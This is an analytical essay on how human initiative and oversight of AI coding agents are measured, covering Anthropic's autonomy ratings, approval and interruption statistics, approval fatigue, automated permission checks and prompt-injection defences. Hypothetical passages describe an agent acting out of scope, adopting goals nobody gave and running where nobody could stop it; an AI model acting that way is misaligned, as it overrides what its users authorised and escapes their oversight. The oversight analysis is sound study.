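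Anthropic uses "decision" for a much smaller unit when it describes how it monitors its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company analysed more than a billion "agent decisions" in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. These are operations that a monitor checks before the agent carries them out. Counted that way, the bug fix contains 20 agent decisions and two human ones, so the human share is 9 per cent.

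A simple count also gives every decision the same weight. Choosing to fix the tax error matters more than choosing when to stop testing, but each counts as one planning decision. A person who made nine minor planning decisions and left the agent the one that determines whether customers get refunds would score 90 per cent. Weighting decisions by their consequences would fix this, but someone would have to judge the consequences, often before they were known.

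Some matters also get settled without anyone deciding them. For example, customers who paid too much tax might be owed refunds. If neither the developer nor the agent thinks of this, the shop keeps the money and the transcript contains no decision for a classifier to list, even though the omission would matter more than most of the decisions in the table.

### Accepting a proposal

The developer's refusal to recalculate the old invoices is fairly clearly her decision, even though the agent raised the subject. If she had agreed, it would be harder to say whose decision it was, because the agent would have thought of the project and she would have authorised it.

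Crediting her makes sense for assigning responsibility, because the agent would not have touched the invoices without her agreement, but crediting the agent makes more sense for measuring task initiative, because the extra work was its idea. Anthropic's classifier has to credit one or the other, and the post gives no rule for such cases.

Choices between options that Claude proposed are probably common. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code's most common reason for stopping on its own was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of such stops. A user who picks one has made a real choice, but Claude decided what the options were. The problem is greatest when the user mainly wants a plan from the session. Planning or exploring was the main activity in 14 per cent of the sessions in the June study.

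Users are credited with 70 per cent of planning decisions. If a fraction *q* of those were acceptances of something Claude proposed, then users originated only 0.7 × (1 − *q*) of all planning decisions, which is about 53 per cent if *q* is a quarter and 35 per cent if *q* is a half. Anthropic summarises its result as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. That summary could be true whether people thought up most of the plan or Claude drafted most of it and people agreed.

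### Two scales called autonomy

Anthropic sampled individual tool calls from its public API and had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of each from 1 to 10, rather than judge who made each decision. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

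| Cluster of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security testers' privilege escalation and credential theft, disguised as ordinary development | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Checking system health during heartbeats | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who ask | 3.2 | 4.4 |
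| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Some of these actions may be simulations. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades went through, for example, and it believes many of the riskiest clusters are security evaluations.

In the heartbeat cluster, somebody chose which systems the agent should check and how often, and the agent reads their status and reports it. The agent has little to decide, yet the cluster's autonomy score is slightly higher than that of cryptocurrency trading, where an agent may be choosing what to buy and when to sell. The most likely explanation is that no person appears in the context of a heartbeat check. A high autonomy score can therefore mean that an agent has wide discretion, or only that no person is present.

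Anthropic set no criteria for each point on the scale and relied on Claude's general judgement, so that the ratings could reflect considerations its researchers hadn't anticipated. It advises comparing scores across actions rather than interpreting any single score. But comparing the scores for heartbeats and trading also misleads readers who take autonomy to mean making one's own decisions.

Anthropic's latest Economic Index report uses a different scale, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), for how much Claude decides on its own in a conversation. Ratings were lowest for calculations, translations and simple questions and answers, and highest for outputs that involve selecting among many possibilities, such as apps, games and presentations. A routine health check would probably rate near the bottom of this scale, although such checks average 8.0 out of 10 on the API scale. The two studies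 measure different things under the name "autonomy", so their ratings are not directly comparable.

Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher on the 1–5 scale than conversations in chat and Cowork. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of the 31 output types, and the gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of the overall gap to people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest to a different mix of outputs.

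A gap of 0.37 is hard to interpret. It covers about 9 per cent of the distance from 1 to 5, and it could arise because 37 sessions in every 100 rate one level higher or because 12 rate three levels higher. The second case would matter much more to someone worried about agents with very wide discretion, but both produce about the same average.

Opus, Anthropic's more capable model line, serves 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but 10 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations. Most of the gap in decision-making between the products remains when both use Sonnet, so Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But people choose the product to suit the job, and someone who opens Claude Code may already intend to delegate more.

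The size of the task may also affect autonomy. Types of output with higher average autonomy tended to use more computation, with a correlation of 0.68 in chat and Cowork. An app involves many more choices than a translated paragraph, so a person who specifies an app in detail over 20 messages may still leave Claude more to decide than a person who pastes in a paragraph and asks for a French translation.

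### What it takes for Claude to "lead"

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. Its main finding was that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work. The index uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks involved in building frontier models and rated how far current systems automate each one.

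| Level | Label | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and join the pieces |
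| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff do each kind of task and how much they involve AI, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level on the scale.

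In August, 26 per cent of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None was at level 5, and more than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent for March, which means nearly all of the rise happened in about five months. Anthropic plans to update the index regularly, but in mid-October EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August figure.

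Work can qualify as Level 4 without the agent helping to decide what the project is for, which is part of leading a project in the ordinary sense. A person makes the high-level request, corrects the agent along the way and approves what it produces. The tax repair would arguably qualify, since the developer made one short request and the agent did nearly all the work, though the agent wasn't leading the shop. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's terms, a person can keep much of the task initiative in work that the index counts as led by Claude.

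The index also can't show how much of that initiative has moved. An agent that runs an experiment a researcher outlined could be at level 4, and so could one that thinks of the experiment itself, gets a quick "yes" and runs it. According to Mint, an AI system at level 5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. The scale has no step between people choosing the problems and the AI system doing everything, so a gradual change in who proposes the work could go unrecorded for a long time.

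The speed of the rise could also mislead. Moving a quarter of the work from level 3 to level 4 raises the average level by only 0.25, but it takes the "leads" share from almost nothing to about a quarter. About two-thirds of the work is one level below the threshold, so another modest improvement could produce another big jump in that share.

The headline share also depends on how the categories are weighted. If each of the 378 finest categories counted equally, 26 per cent would be about 98 of them. If categories were weighted by their number of sampled tasks, 26 per cent would be about 3,900 of the 15,000 tasks, which might fall into far fewer categories. If Anthropic also used its July list to rate February, the list would leave out any kind of work that staff had stopped doing in between.

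### Claude as investigator and judge

A separate model acts as the judge, so the model that gathered the evidence doesn't grade its own account. But both are versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots, and they depend on the same records. Those records probably cover agents' work more fully than researchers' work, which would push ratings up. An agent's work leaves a detailed log, while a researcher who works out the next experiment on a walk may leave only a one-line message. Staff may also write "I ran the evaluation" when an agent ran it, which would push ratings down.

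Asking the staff directly also has problems. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. An index built from 15,000 tasks in hundreds of categories has a larger sample and more detail, but it raises doubts about Claude's calibration instead of the staff's. Epoch AI calls even its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective".

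Outside evaluators may be able to check Claude's ratings by rating a sample of the same tasks and comparing the results. Anthropic intends to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to an employee's, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

METR did a related study with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements for their own work. Development did not yet rely on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these might soon matter more. METR's findings fit an index with most of the work below level 4 and none at level 5, but they don't confirm the figure of 26 per cent. The public also can't examine much of the basis for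 these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions.

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to a stock-market filing described by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. According to the same filing, engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. The share of code that Claude writes mostly measures execution, because Claude could write all of the code in a project even if people had planned every feature.

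Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems also takes up more of the staff's interactive AI sessions than it used to, rising from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, according to an Anthropic study from October described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Some of that work is planning, and some is just keeping agents running.

The harder problem is review, which people must still do for work to count as level 4. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the same study, says that in some teams reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take more than half of the working week. If people in those teams approve results without reading them, their work has moved close to level 5. The records would still show a person requesting the work and approving the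 result, so a model rating it from those records would probably still put it at level 4.

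## Do approvals, interruptions and answers to the AI's questions count as human initiative?

People's inputs while an agent works don't all show initiative. People interrupt the agent, correct it or change the requirements without being asked. But they answer questions because the agent asked, and they approve commands because the product won't run them otherwise. An approval also leaves the same log entry whether the person read the request or approved it without reading.

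In the tax repair, the developer's "no" about the old invoices answered the agent's question, so she initiated nothing after her opening prompt. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes similar distinctions in its five levels of autonomy, in which the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

A count that combines approvals, interruptions and answers can move in the opposite direction from human initiative. Suppose the developer's logs show the following inputs, excluding prompts that set tasks, in three weeks.

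| Week | Volunteered | Requested | Demanded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She works as usual | 10 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| She works under stricter permission settings and corrects the agent less | 4 | 8 | 60 | 72 |
| She works as usual but turns on automatic approval | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

Between the first week and the second, the total doubles while her volunteered inputs fall by 60 per cent. In the third week the total is less than half of the first week's, although she steps in unprompted just as often. If the count includes approvals, a changed permission setting alone could therefore produce a fall in interventions per session, such as the one Anthropic reported for its own employees.

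### How Claude Code users change with experience

By default, Claude Code asked users to approve every file write and shell command, but they could always switch these requests off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic found in its February study that experienced users did so more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent.

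More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. Users who approve each step can object before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while users who let it run have to step in when it goes wrong. Interruptions nearly doubled with experience as approvals fell, which suggests that experienced users hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Users also interrupt without being asked, so on this reading they take more initiative with experience, even though a merged count of their inputs may fall. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

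Anthropic concedes that other explanations could account for some of the pattern. The product's default is for new users to approve actions one by one, so part of the rise in automatic approval may be people changing a setting that never suited them. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input, which would raise interruptions even if nobody monitored the agent more closely. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before release, and that the shift may be slower or look different in other fields.

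A changing mix of users, a problem Anthropic raises when discussing turn length, also matters here. The two curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. The right-hand end of each curve therefore describes very heavy users, who may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much individuals change.

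The interruption rate also leaves out a common way of objecting, which is to reject a permission request. Anthropic treats approving and interrupting as separate ways to supervise. Suppose a new user who approves actions by hand gets four permission requests per turn and rejects 3 per cent of them, which is Anthropic's later average. If the rejections are independent, she rejects at least one request in about 11 per cent of turns (1 − 0.97⁴). If she also interrupts in 5 per cent of turns, she objects in up to 16 per cent. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts in 9 per cent of turns objects less often, despite her higher interruption rate.

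Longer turns could have a similar effect, because they give people more to interrupt. In Anthropic's June study, each prompt led to about five actions in novice sessions and twelve in expert ones. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if turns grew in the same proportion, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

Developers' own accounts support part of the monitoring explanation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3 per cent said they check the result once it has finished. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, who reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an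 unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. These interventions are good evidence of initiative because the developers disagreed with the agent's plan.

Watching doesn't always give people that much influence, though. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) opens with interviews of 12 developers who had used coding agents for over a year, and concludes that a fundamental gap separates watching an agent from controlling it. A user who can only stop the whole run may let a small mistake pass because stopping is too disruptive. Twelve interviews can't establish how common this is, but it is one reason a low interruption rate needn't mean that people were content with what they saw.

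### Why people interrupt and why Claude stops

Claude Code asks users for clarification more often than they interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increase faster with complexity than interruptions do. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and listed the most common reasons.

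| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick one of several approaches it had suggested | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude had hung, was slow or was doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
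| To ask for a password or other access it needed | 12% | They wanted to do the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| To have an action approved first | 11% | To change the requirements partway through | 5% |

Volunteered inputs vary in how much initiative they show. A user who stops a program because it has hung is reacting to a fault, while one who changes the requirements is making a new planning decision. Only 5 per cent of interruptions change the requirements. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they do so to change the requirements in about one turn in 220 (0.09 × 0.05). Users interrupt much more often to correct the agent or supply missing context, and many of those interruptions probably change how the agent does the work.

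Answers to Claude's questions vary just as much. Someone who pastes in a password or a test result lets the work continue but decides little about it. Requests for these make up a third of Claude's stops. Someone who clarifies a vague request may settle the goal of the whole session. Even though the agent noticed the gap, the clarification is a substantial human contribution that a count limited to volunteered inputs would miss.

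The agent still decides when this contribution happens. Anthropic describes the questions as Claude limiting its own autonomy, but notes that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency. It also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before acting, may affect the figures. If a new version of Claude asked twice as many questions, the number of human inputs would rise even if its users had not changed.

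### Approval by habit

People accept nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97 per cent. The figures may cover different users or periods, so the difference between them isn't good evidence of a trend.

A 97 per cent acceptance rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because a careful reader would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Measuring how carefully people read requires seeing how they respond to requests they ought to refuse.

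Anthropic reports an experiment of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

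The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The stakes were low from the start of the session, though, so they don't easily explain the drop from 17 to 5 per cent. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as they pile up.

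Surveys give a more favourable picture, but they also suggest that many approvals involve little thought. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since the answers were self-reported. Three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so approvals may involve more thought when the consequences are larger.

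Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, so general carelessness doesn't explain the pattern. These developers seem to save their attention for the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not be enough. But the heaviest users may be both the most likely to hear of incidents and the most likely to approve without close review, and the survey can't rule this out.

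Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The agents may have improved in the meantime, which would justify some of the leniency.

Reading an approval request carefully may not help if the request leaves out something important. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and traced 31 partly to approval requests that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could do anything. These reports only cover cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval requests are this uninformative.

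Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents and 3 per cent of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Users who ask for a plan probably expect to revise it, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, weighting both kinds of approval equally in a log would hide most of the difference.

### Measuring how much the human decided

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes using entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome in bits, to measure how much a human adds to a joint decision. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has 0. With the rejection rates above, the answer to a permission request has an entropy of about 0.19 bits and the answer to a plan about 0.96, five times as much.

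Their measure compares the uncertainty about the outcome before and after an observer learns what the automation did. If *Z* is the action that finally happens and *Y* is the automation's output, the human's share is

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*)

Here H(*Z*) is the entropy of the outcome, and H(*Z*|*Y*) is the entropy that remains once *Y* is known. The share is 0 when the automation's output completely determines the outcome and 1 when the outcome is independent of the automation.

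Suppose a checking program labels 80 of the agent's commands as safe and 20 as risky. The developer sees each label and decides whether to run the command.

| What the developer does | "Safe" commands run | "Risky" commands run | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every label | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Overrides one "risky" label | 80 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 8% |
| Overrides four labels of each kind | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52% |
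| Decides without regard to the labels | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 100% |
| Does the opposite of every label | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In the third row she runs 80 of the 100 commands, so H(*Z*) is 0.72 bits. Knowing the label leaves 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.37 bits of uncertainty, and 0.37 ÷ 0.72 is about 52 per cent. She made all 100 final decisions in every row, so counting human decisions would give 100 per cent each time.

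Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system in which a machine classifies objects as targets and a human has the final say. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's share fell below 20 per cent, and when it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. The human in this model is attentive and perfectly rational, but gains little by departing from the machine's more accurate classifications. So an approver's contribution can shrink as AI systems improve, even without approval fatigue.

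The model also applies to the shift from approving actions to monitoring them. It gave the human the same share whether the weapon fired only if the human authorised it or fired unless the human stopped it, because the same information goes into the same decision. This supports Anthropic's view that people can give up approvals without giving up influence. But the model leaves out time, and a person watching a coding agent may have only seconds to stop a command.

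The measure works poorly for ordinary permission requests. The agent always proposes running the command, so if *Y* is only its recommendation, *Y* never varies. A developer who refused three requests in 100 at random would then score 100 per cent. The general version avoids this by including in *Y* everything the automation observed, analysed and selected, but it has a different problem. If the developer refuses every deletion as a matter of principle, the command predicts her answer and she scores 0 per cent, even though she chose the rule herself.

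The measure therefore captures what a person adds beyond the automation's information, which is not quite the same as initiative. It also assumes stable behaviour, an assumption that fails when people approve more readily after 50 requests. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the measure at intervals when behaviour changes.

### Asking only when a policy requires it

If habitual approvals contribute little, product designers have good reason to ask for fewer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that asks for approval only when it can't show that an action complies with a stated security policy. The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

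The system labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. If the developer tells her agent to issue a refund, the instruction is trusted and the refund goes ahead. If the agent decides to issue a refund after reading a customer's email, the email may have influenced the decision, so a person has to approve the refund.

Prudentia can also ask the person to endorse an email instead of approving each task in it. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks, each of which would otherwise need its own approval. Endorsing the email lets the agent do all ten, so the number of human inputs drops from ten to one. The person has arguably exercised as much judgement, since she read the whole list, but she has lost the chance to stop partway through.

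Kolluri and colleagues measure the demand on people by the total number of human interventions across the tasks an agent completes, and by the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* interventions each. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It finishes six without help, two after one approval each and one after five approvals, and fails the last. The total is seven interventions, and the completion rate is 60 per cent with no interventions allowed, 80 per cent with at most one and 90 per cent with at most five. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that may encounter hidden instructions, Prudentia cut the total by a factor of up to 1.9.

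No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the actions that the policy couldn't clear and assumed that a person would have approved them. The policy protects against untrusted data, but not against an agent that does more than it was asked to do. If the agent recalculated the old invoices after reading only trusted files, Prudentia would not require approval, even though nobody requested the work.

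Policies that users write themselves don't necessarily reduce the number of questions either. Salerno and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yan, in which people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When participants could set standing rules in advance, they chose "ask" for most of them, which left those decisions to be made when the agent acted.

Claude Code now uses a looser version of the same idea. In its auto mode, a model checks risky actions against rules and against what the user has asked for. When the model blocks an action, the agent tries another way, and the system turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, though he points out that auto mode would have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's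 test.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026, except where users or administrators had chosen otherwise. Any series of approval counts from Claude Code therefore has a break at that date. The rise in automatic approval with experience, from 20 to over 40 per cent, was measured under the old default. Many beginners now start without the approval requests that experienced users used to switch off, so a new measurement could show a much smaller rise even if people come to trust the tool in the same way as before.

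### Rationing a person's attention

Agents also need to limit their questions because one person may supervise many of them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one human, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search existing records for it, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the human.

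Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30. That probability falls to 0.21 after one failure, 0.14 after two and 0.08 after three. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

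The best time to ask also depends on factors other than the agent's uncertainty. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it continues. Which question the person should answer first depends on the others waiting. In 864 simulated cases, Wang, Liu and Wang's method for coordinating these choices reduced a combined measure of delays, searches and interruptions by 18 to 31 per cent on average, compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, but a tired supervisor may make mistakes.

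Under such a system, the number of questions depends on the developer's schedule as much as on her involvement. If she can answer six questions an hour and runs four agents, each gets at most 1.5 answers an hour. If she runs eight, each gets at most 0.75, though she is just as busy. The agents may also withdraw questions when they find the answers themselves, so counting questions asked would suggest more human involvement than counting questions answered.

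## Do these numbers track the kind of initiative that matters for safety?

Run lengths, trigger shares, usage labels and approval counts describe how people and agents divide the work. Whether they matter for safety depends on what people fear an agent might do on its own initiative, and "initiative" can have at least four meanings in a safety argument.

An agent might start activity that nobody asked for. In the online shop, a heartbeat could wake the agent at night, and the agent could decide to check every product page for broken links. It might adopt a goal that nobody gave it, for instance by finding another agent's request for help and working on that instead of the tax repair. It might take an out-of-scope action, meaning something the people responsible had not asked for or authorised, such as recalculating the old invoices. Or it might continue where nobody could notice and stop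 it, as the nightly test run would if the developer were on a long flight.

These things often occur together, but they don't have to. The link check is uninvited, but it serves the developer's standing order to keep the shop running well. Recalculating the invoices is out of scope, but it serves her goal of correct tax and happens in a run she started. The nightly run does exactly what she scheduled, even if no one can reach her.

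Existing definitions tend to merge them. Lassiter and Bent's survey separates autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, from goal-directed behaviour. But its goal-directed behaviour covers both forming and achieving objectives, so it includes an agent that invents a project as well as one that finishes somebody else's. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define proactivity as the amount of goal-directed behaviour a system can take without a user directly specifying it. By that definition, opening a file the user didn't mention and breaking into another company's servers are both proactive. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their five levels on how far developers design an agent to act without the user, which leaves out anything the agent does against its design.

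The table matches the measures to the four meanings.

| Measure | Starts activity unasked | Adopts a goal nobody gave | Acts out of scope | Continues where nobody could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn duration, actions per prompt | No, because a person's input opens every turn | No | Only the number of opportunities | Partly: how long nobody intervened, not whether anyone could have |
| Human-started share of runs | Yes, if the platform records triggers | No | No | Weakly: scheduled runs are less likely to have someone watching |
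| Regularity of timing | Weakly | No | No | No |
| Directive or automated use | No | No | No | Weakly: the person added little |
| Share of planning decisions, in Anthropic's interactive sessions | No, because scheduled runs are left out | Partly: whether the agent chose, not whose goal it served | Partly: whether the agent chose, not whether it was allowed to | No |
| Human involvement in a tool call | No | No | No | Partly, if the transcript shows the person |
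| Interruptions and refusals | No | Partly, if someone objects to the aim | Partly, if someone catches the action | Partly: someone was paying attention at that moment |

Of the measures in the table, only the human-started share bears directly on whether an AI starts work uninvited, and a nightly test run lowers that share even though the developer asked for the run. None of the measures bears directly on out-of-scope actions, because none records what people authorised.

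### How risk could grow with unattended work

The numbers would still matter if harm grows with the amount of unchecked work. Suppose the developer's agent misreads a tax rule in its third action. Five later actions may rest on the mistake if the agent stops after its eighth action, and 797 may if it works overnight and stops after its 800th.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a particular weakness of agents in long-horizon planning. There is no correct answer to check such a plan against, and early errors compound over every later step. The report also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by over 30 countries, which concluded that agents' failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. A long gap between human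 inputs is at least a rough sign that people had few such opportunities.

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system". They reviewed agent products and earlier research and considered how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. When an inaccurate model runs a multi-step agent, its errors cascade from one step to the next. An agent with more freedom can also create processes that its guardrails don't cover because people didn't foresee them. Operations that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read customers' emails and post on a shop's public page could publish a customer's address.

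This is a reasoned argument that doesn't measure how often agents cause harm at each level. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) adds little independent support, because its discussion of rising risk reports what earlier work had observed. Mitchell and colleagues also find benefits that grow with autonomy, including assistance and, for accurate systems, efficiency. They think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks than fully autonomous ones, depending on the task and the kind of human involvement.

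Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much control people cede to the model, which isn't the same as time or number of steps. With a simple tool call, people decide which functions the program carries out and the model decides how. With a multi-step agent, people decide only which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code. None of these levels depends on who starts the run, and the sample code for the top level takes a user's request as its input. An agent could therefore move from the lowest level to the highest while the human-started share stayed at 100 per cent.

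### Ten steps and a thousand steps

The argument from unattended work can be put in numbers. If an AI takes *n* steps, or actions, before a person looks, and each has the same chance *p* of being out of scope, the expected number of out-of-scope actions is *n* × *p*. The values of *p* below are invented.

| Run | Steps | Chance per step | Expected out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, less reliable agent | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
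| Long run, more reliable agent | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Long run, less reliable agent | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

The more reliable agent runs 100 times as long but takes a tenth as many out-of-scope actions on average, so ranking the two runs by length would rate the safer one as riskier. Length still matters, because the less reliable agent has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of taking at least one out-of-scope action if it is left alone for 1,000 steps.

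Turn length is a fair guide to risk for the same agent doing the same kind of work, but a poor one for comparing different agents or tracking one product over time. In Claude Code, for example, the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from about 25 to about 45 minutes in late 2025. If the chance of an out-of-scope action per minute fell by more than about 44 per cent over those months (1 − 25/45), such actions became rarer in these turns even though the turns grew longer.

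Counting the out-of-scope actions may not be enough, though, because later work can build on them. If nobody checks until the end, the expected number of steps that follow an out-of-scope action is *p* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2. That is 0.045 for the short run and about 0.5, or 11 times as many, for the long run by the more reliable agent. Which figure matters depends on the harm. The count of actions is enough for something like deleting a customer database, which does its damage at once, but a wrong assumption about tax does more damage with every file that relies on it.

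Very small chances are also hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million steps with no out-of-scope action, which is 3,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise such an action.

### Long or scheduled runs that do very little

Some agents look very independent but can do little harm. In Anthropic's ratings of tool calls on its public API, heartbeat checks scored near the top for autonomy and near the bottom for risk. Calls that send meeting reminders averaged 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, and calls that watch an inbox and alert staff to urgent messages averaged 7.5 and 1.7.

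An agent that watches an inbox would lower a company's human-started share each time it started on its own. If it ran continuously, it might also have the company's longest unattended run. Yet its errors would usually be missed or unnecessary alerts. A company that replaced 1,000 hourly checks with one person-started run that rewrites its billing system would raise its human-started share but probably take on more risk.

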